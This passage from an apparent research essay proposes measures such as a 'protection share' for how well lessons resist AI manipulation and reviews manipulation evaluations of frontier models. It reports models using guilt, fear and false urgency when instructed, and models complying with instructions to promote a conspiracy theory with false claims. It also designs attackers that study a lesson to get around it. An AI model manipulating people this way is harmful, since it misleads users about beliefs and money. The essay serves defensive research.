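Governments are funding AI tutors, mostly to improve schoolwork. Estonia's government pays half the cost of AI Leap, and private partners pay the rest. In June 2026, the British government chose six companies to help develop AI tutoring tools for schools, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026). Adding a tested lesson on manipulation to such tools would probably cost much less than building a separate programme and finding students for it.

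Support for work on misinformation shrank in the United States in 2025. In January, Meta announced that it would stop paying independent fact-checkers there and rely on notes written by users. In April, the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for research on misinformation, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. Critics had accused such programmes of suppressing lawful speech, and the administration gave this as its reason for closing the office. These decisions reduced the services and research available, but that does not show how they affected what people believe.

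They also make the public more dependent on AI companies for information about misuse. OpenAI's investigators uncovered how the Russian and Iranian campaigns used ChatGPT, and OpenAI decided what to publish and how to rate the campaigns' impact. The company has data that no outside researcher has, but it has a commercial interest in how dangerous its product appears.

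## How the balance could be measured

To find out whether protection keeps up with manipulation, researchers have to measure how much a lesson, warning or alert reduces the effect of an attack, and how much it also reduces the effect of an honest message. Records of misuse aren't enough, because even complete records would show only how often people try to manipulate others with AI.

### Protection share and selectivity

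The basic measure is the protection share:

protection share = 1 − (attack effect with protection ÷ attack effect without it)

If an attack moves unprotected people by 10 points and protected people by 6, the protection share is 40%. The share is 100% if the attack no longer works, more than 100% if protected people move away from the attacker's claim, and negative if the protection backfires.

Protection can also weaken honest persuasion, such as a doctor's good argument for a vaccine. The matching figures are:

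honest loss = 1 − (honest message's effect with protection ÷ its effect without it)

selectivity = protection share − honest loss

A lesson with a protection share of 40% and an honest loss of 10% has a selectivity of 30 percentage points. If both figures were 40%, selectivity would be zero, and the lesson would only have made people harder to persuade of anything. Selectivity separates better judgement from general suspicion in responses to persuasion, roughly as signal detection does for headlines.

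A lesson can also change people's beliefs before anyone tries to manipulate them, so a proper test needs some people who get no message at all. The table uses invented figures for the average change in belief in a false claim.

| | No message | Misleading message | Honest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Lesson | −3 | +3 | −12 |

Without the lesson, each message moves belief by 10 points. With it, the misleading message moves belief from −3 to +3, or 6 points, and the honest one moves it from −3 to −12, or 9 points. As in the earlier example, the lesson reduces the effect of the misleading message by 40% and that of the honest one by 10%, a difference of 30 percentage points. A study without the "no message" column would compare +10 with +3 and report a protection share of 70%, because it would count the 3-point correction from the lesson as resistance to the misleading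 message.

The shares have no units, so researchers can calculate them on any scale. But researchers can't use them to rank two protections tested against different attacks, and the shares are unreliable when the attack is weak. If an attack moves people by only 2 points, an error of 1 point in the protected group's result changes the share by 50 percentage points.

### Putting existing studies on this scale

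Orchinik and Rand's warning about LLMs has a protection share of about 48%. Its selectivity is unknown because they haven't tested the warning on persuasion that benefits people.

Orchinik and Rand got the 48% by calculating a percentage reduction for each of 32 combinations of warning with topic or persuasion strategy, then averaging the percentages. Dividing the pooled reduction of 2.06 points by the pooled change of 8.42 gives only about a quarter, because these are separate averages.

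The two methods can disagree. Suppose a warning halves persuasion on two topics, from 4 points to 2 on one and from 16 to 8 on the other. The average percentage reduction is 50%. But if the researchers measured the first topic much more precisely, an average in points might give it 90% of the weight, and the average reduction would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 points. If the average persuasive effect without a warning weights the topics equally, it is 10 points. Dividing 2.6 by 10 gives a reduction of 26%, although the warning halved persuasion on both topics.

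Something similar probably happened here. The first study put 1,992 people into only two of the 32 estimates, while the second spread 1,216 people over 15 topics. The pooled reduction of 2.06 points is close to the first study's 1.81 and well below the second's 3.2 to 3.5. The 8.42 is also very uncertain (plausible range 0.5 to 16.3), so dividing by it is risky. The 48% is the better summary if the warning removes a similar fraction everywhere, and the results didn't vary significantly between topics.

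The choice of analysis matters even more for MindFort. The table shows protection shares calculated two ways, from the averages that Szabó and colleagues reported and from their mixed-effects model.

| Lesson | Share from raw averages | Share from mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 77% | 19% |
| Reading | 17% | 26% |
| Writing | 26% | 2% |

The chatbot is far ahead in one column but behind reading in the other. In the model, its advantage over no lesson was 0.32 points (standard error 0.38), which is not statistically significant. Even if the essay's effect without a lesson were known exactly, the chatbot's protection share could plausibly lie anywhere from about −25% to 62%. The 77% is outside that range, probably because of how the researchers removed outliers. Calculating both columns also requires assuming that every step on the certainty scale is the same size. MindFort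 did not test selectivity, since every essay was misleading.

The election chatbot can't be scored on this scale. After participants in Linegar and colleagues' study read the rumours, belief had risen by 0.19 points in the placebo group and fallen by 0.13 in the prebunked group. From these numbers, the formula gives a protection share of 168%, which makes no sense as a measure of resistance.

The published results don't show how belief would have changed in people who never read the rumours. Suppose the placebo group's belief would have stayed the same without the articles, so that the articles normally raised belief by 0.19 points. If prebunking alone would have lowered belief by 0.13 points, the articles had no effect on prebunked people, and the protection share is 100%. If prebunking alone would have lowered it by 0.32 points, the articles raised it by the usual 0.19, and the share is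 zero. The published results fit both cases equally well.

The live alerts in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* can also be placed on the scale, with a protection share of 78%, but they relied on perfect knowledge of the chatbot's tactics, and nobody tested them on honest advice.

Published figures give both the protection share and the honest loss in just one case, the instruction to use only true claims. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, this instruction cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory from 11.9 points to 4.55, a protection share of 62%. It cut the effect of debunking from 12.9 points to 10.98, an honest loss of 15%. Selectivity, the difference between the two percentages, is therefore about 47 points. The drop in debunking's effect wasn't statistically significant, so the honest loss may be zero.

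However, the comparison wasn't randomised, and the debunking AI without the instruction was free to invent evidence, so its persuasion wasn't necessarily honest. Most importantly, the instruction only restrained the persuader. Listeners learned nothing from it, so they would be no better protected against a different chatbot.

### A two-sided experiment

No study described here has had one model teach people to resist manipulation and then try to manipulate them. Such an experiment could start from the six groups in the invented table above and give people who don't get the real lesson one on an unrelated subject. The model would have the same computing power in both roles, and the researchers would spend as long on the tutor's instructions as on the attacker's.

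The messages would be about claims that participants were unsure of but whose truth or falsity is well established. Some of the claims would be true and some false, so someone who had learned to reject everything would do badly. Some of the misleading messages should contain only true statements, to test whether the lesson protects against paltering.

Researchers should also delay the attack, randomly assigning people to face it a day, a month or three months after the lesson. Each person would face only one attack, so that none served as practice for another. Half the attackers would know nothing about the lesson, while the other half would have its full text, instructions to find a way around it and a chance to rehearse on simulated learners. If the protection share fell from 50% against the uninformed attackers to 10% against the informed ones, the lesson would be of little use once it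 became popular.

Testing several generations of models would show which way the balance is moving. An old and a new model can be paired as tutor and attacker in four ways, and the mixed pairings matter because a school may keep an old tutor long after attackers have upgraded. A rising protection share wouldn't necessarily mean that people were safer. If the attack's effect grows from 10 points to 15 between generations while the protection share rises from 40% to 50%, the effect that gets through still rises from 6 points to 7.5. Researchers should therefore report both the protection share and the effect that gets through.

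The experiment would need a lot of people, but not an impossible number. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a lesson weakens an attack, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 4 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ reduction in points)²

In the DISARM study, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 24 points. If an attack moves people by 10 points and the lesson halves that, a study needs about 720 people per group, or about 4,300 across six groups. That covers one delay, one kind of attacker and one pair of models. Hackenburg and colleagues' levers study had 76,977 participants, enough for about 17 such combinations. Estimating selectivity equally well would take more people, because selectivity is the difference between two uncertain shares.

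People's freedom to decline the lesson is the hardest thing to include in a study. Researchers could offer the lesson to a random half of a large group, then compare the two halves, whether or not people took it. But if only one person in ten accepts, the average difference between the halves shrinks to a tenth of what it would be if everyone accepted, and detecting it takes a hundred times as many people. It would be more practical to measure uptake in one study and the lesson's effect in another, then combine them with the reach equation from the earlier section on cost. Researchers could also pay a random sample of people who declined the lesson to take it, to find out whether it works on reluctant learners.

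People should be free to end the conversation with the attacker too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* recommends recording whether, when and why they do. A lesson could be very effective if it made people leave manipulative conversations sooner, even if they got no better at arguing.

### What developers and public bodies measure now

Companies and governments already run large experiments on manipulation, mostly to find out how dangerous a model is. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model argued for one side of a public policy debate, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements.

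The model used manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency in 30.3% of its replies about policy when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8% when they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. Yet the two sets of instructions often had similar effects on people, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief. A test that only counts manipulative messages could therefore wrongly rank how much models influence people.

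The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. A protection that works for British voters may therefore need separate testing on Indian investors.

These studies inform a formal threshold in Google DeepMind's framework for severe risks, which has covered harmful manipulation since September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to the point where it could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. It calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't specify how far beliefs must shift or how many people must be affected. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework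 Report* (2025) found that the model manipulated people more effectively than non-AI material did, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models, and that it stayed below the alert level.

The framework includes protection, but as an assumption. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security against theft for models that reach the threshold, partly because of "the viability of social defenses against large-scale misuse". A protection share would measure whether such defences work. When Axios asked what the company was doing about the danger for *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative pointed to its new set of evaluations.

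Google DeepMind could test protection with fairly little extra work by giving some participants in its studies a warning or lesson first. The studies already include one version of the model that deliberately uses manipulative tactics and another instructed not to deceive, so the added groups would give a rough idea of selectivity, meaning whether protection reduces the influence of manipulation more than that of honest persuasion. The studies would also need a group that saw no persuasive material, because the existing control group read slanted information cards.

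OpenAI has moved in the other direction. It originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the framework and said it would rely on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those investigations produced the reports on Russian and Iranian operators described in the previous section. The reports show what some manipulators did but don't measure how well the targets resisted.

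In Europe, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the major risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the code and the AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The code covers assessing and reducing the risks from developers' models, but not testing whether a lesson helps the public.

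Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute led the levers study of what makes chatbots persuasive. A government institute would also be well placed to run the two-sided experiment, since it has no product to defend. In the work described here, the institute did not test any protection for users.

Another kind of test checks whether models try to persuade people of harmful things. In the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), a second LLM reads a model's reply and judges whether the model tried to persuade as instructed. Costello and colleagues used APE's judge on real conversations, so they could compare persuasion attempts with their effects. The table shows what happened when they told four models to promote a conspiracy theory.

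| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Claims that were false | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Measuring attempts clearly separates GPT-5.2 from the other models. Among the three models that complied, the share of false claims is a poor predictor of how much they changed beliefs, because Claude made the fewest false claims but changed beliefs at least as much as the others did.

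Tests of whether a model attempts manipulation measure only the protection that developers build into it. They can't show whether a person could resist a model that does try to manipulate them. So the main programmes measure either how strong a model's manipulation is or how often it refuses to manipulate. Most measurements of how well users are protected come from separate academic studies.

### Deceiving people to learn how to protect them

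An experiment on manipulation has to mislead some participants, and researchers limit the harm in different ways. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities, so nobody could lose savings in a bad fund or take a harmful pill. They stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up, and afterwards explained the deception in a video and a compulsory quiz. Linegar and colleagues avoided a false cover story. They used articles already public, never told participants the rumours were true, and asked how credible they found them.

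Explaining the deception to participants is enough only if it undoes the effect. Costello and colleagues measured belief again after their correction and confirmed that it had worked. Szabó and colleagues showed their explanation even to people who quit early, but afterwards asked participants only about motivation, so they don't know whether people's certainty about brushing their teeth recovered. In the DISARM study, people trusted AI less in general afterwards, whether or not they had seen the alerts. That could make them more careful or put them off a useful tutor.

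Delayed attacks also complicate consent. People should agree in advance to an experiment that may mislead them months later, but telling them so warns them. If every group gets the same notice, the comparison between them remains fair, but the attack will be weaker than in real life. Researchers could instead ask people to agree to a study whose full purpose they will learn only at the end. That preserves more of the surprise but requires more trust from participants, and it would be hard to justify for anything riskier than a harmless false belief.

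Invented topics are safer because a leftover false belief about a fictional supplement does no damage. But people can't use what they already know to judge claims about invented topics, and that knowledge is one of their best defences. An experiment that used only such topics could make people look more vulnerable than they are, and make lessons that teach facts look less effective than they are.

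### Ratings and actions

Most protection studies measure what people say they believe, but people may not act on those beliefs. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, talking to the AI changed beliefs about public policy, investments and health. On public policy, it also made people more willing to sign a petition but had no significant effect on donations. On investments, it made people more likely to stake a small bonus. On health, it had no significant effect on either action the researchers measured.

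Protection may also change opinions more than actions. In the DISARM study, the alerts made people see the chatbot as much less ethical (by 0.85 standard deviations), but reduced their intention to follow its advice by less (0.52). The second figure measures intentions, which people may not act on. When Costello and colleagues asked people what they would post on social media, changes in their answers correlated only moderately with changes in belief (0.41 after promotion and 0.34 after debunking).

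Researchers can calculate a protection share for actions in the same way. Suppose 20% of people choose a bad investment without any persuasion, and 40% choose it after talking to a manipulative chatbot. Suppose also that 35% of people who took a lesson choose it after the same conversation, and that the lesson makes no difference when there is no attack. The lesson has then reduced the attack's effect from 20 percentage points to 15, so the protection share for actions is 25%, even if the same lesson halved the attack's effect on people's stated beliefs.

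The stakes in such tests have to be small. Someone risking a £1 bonus may think less carefully, or resist manipulation less, than someone investing their savings. Researchers could get closer to real decisions by having people manage a larger sum over several weeks, mixing the manipulative advice with ordinary messages, and guaranteeing that nobody loses money. But participants would have to believe until the end that their choices mattered, so researchers would have to deceive them for longer.
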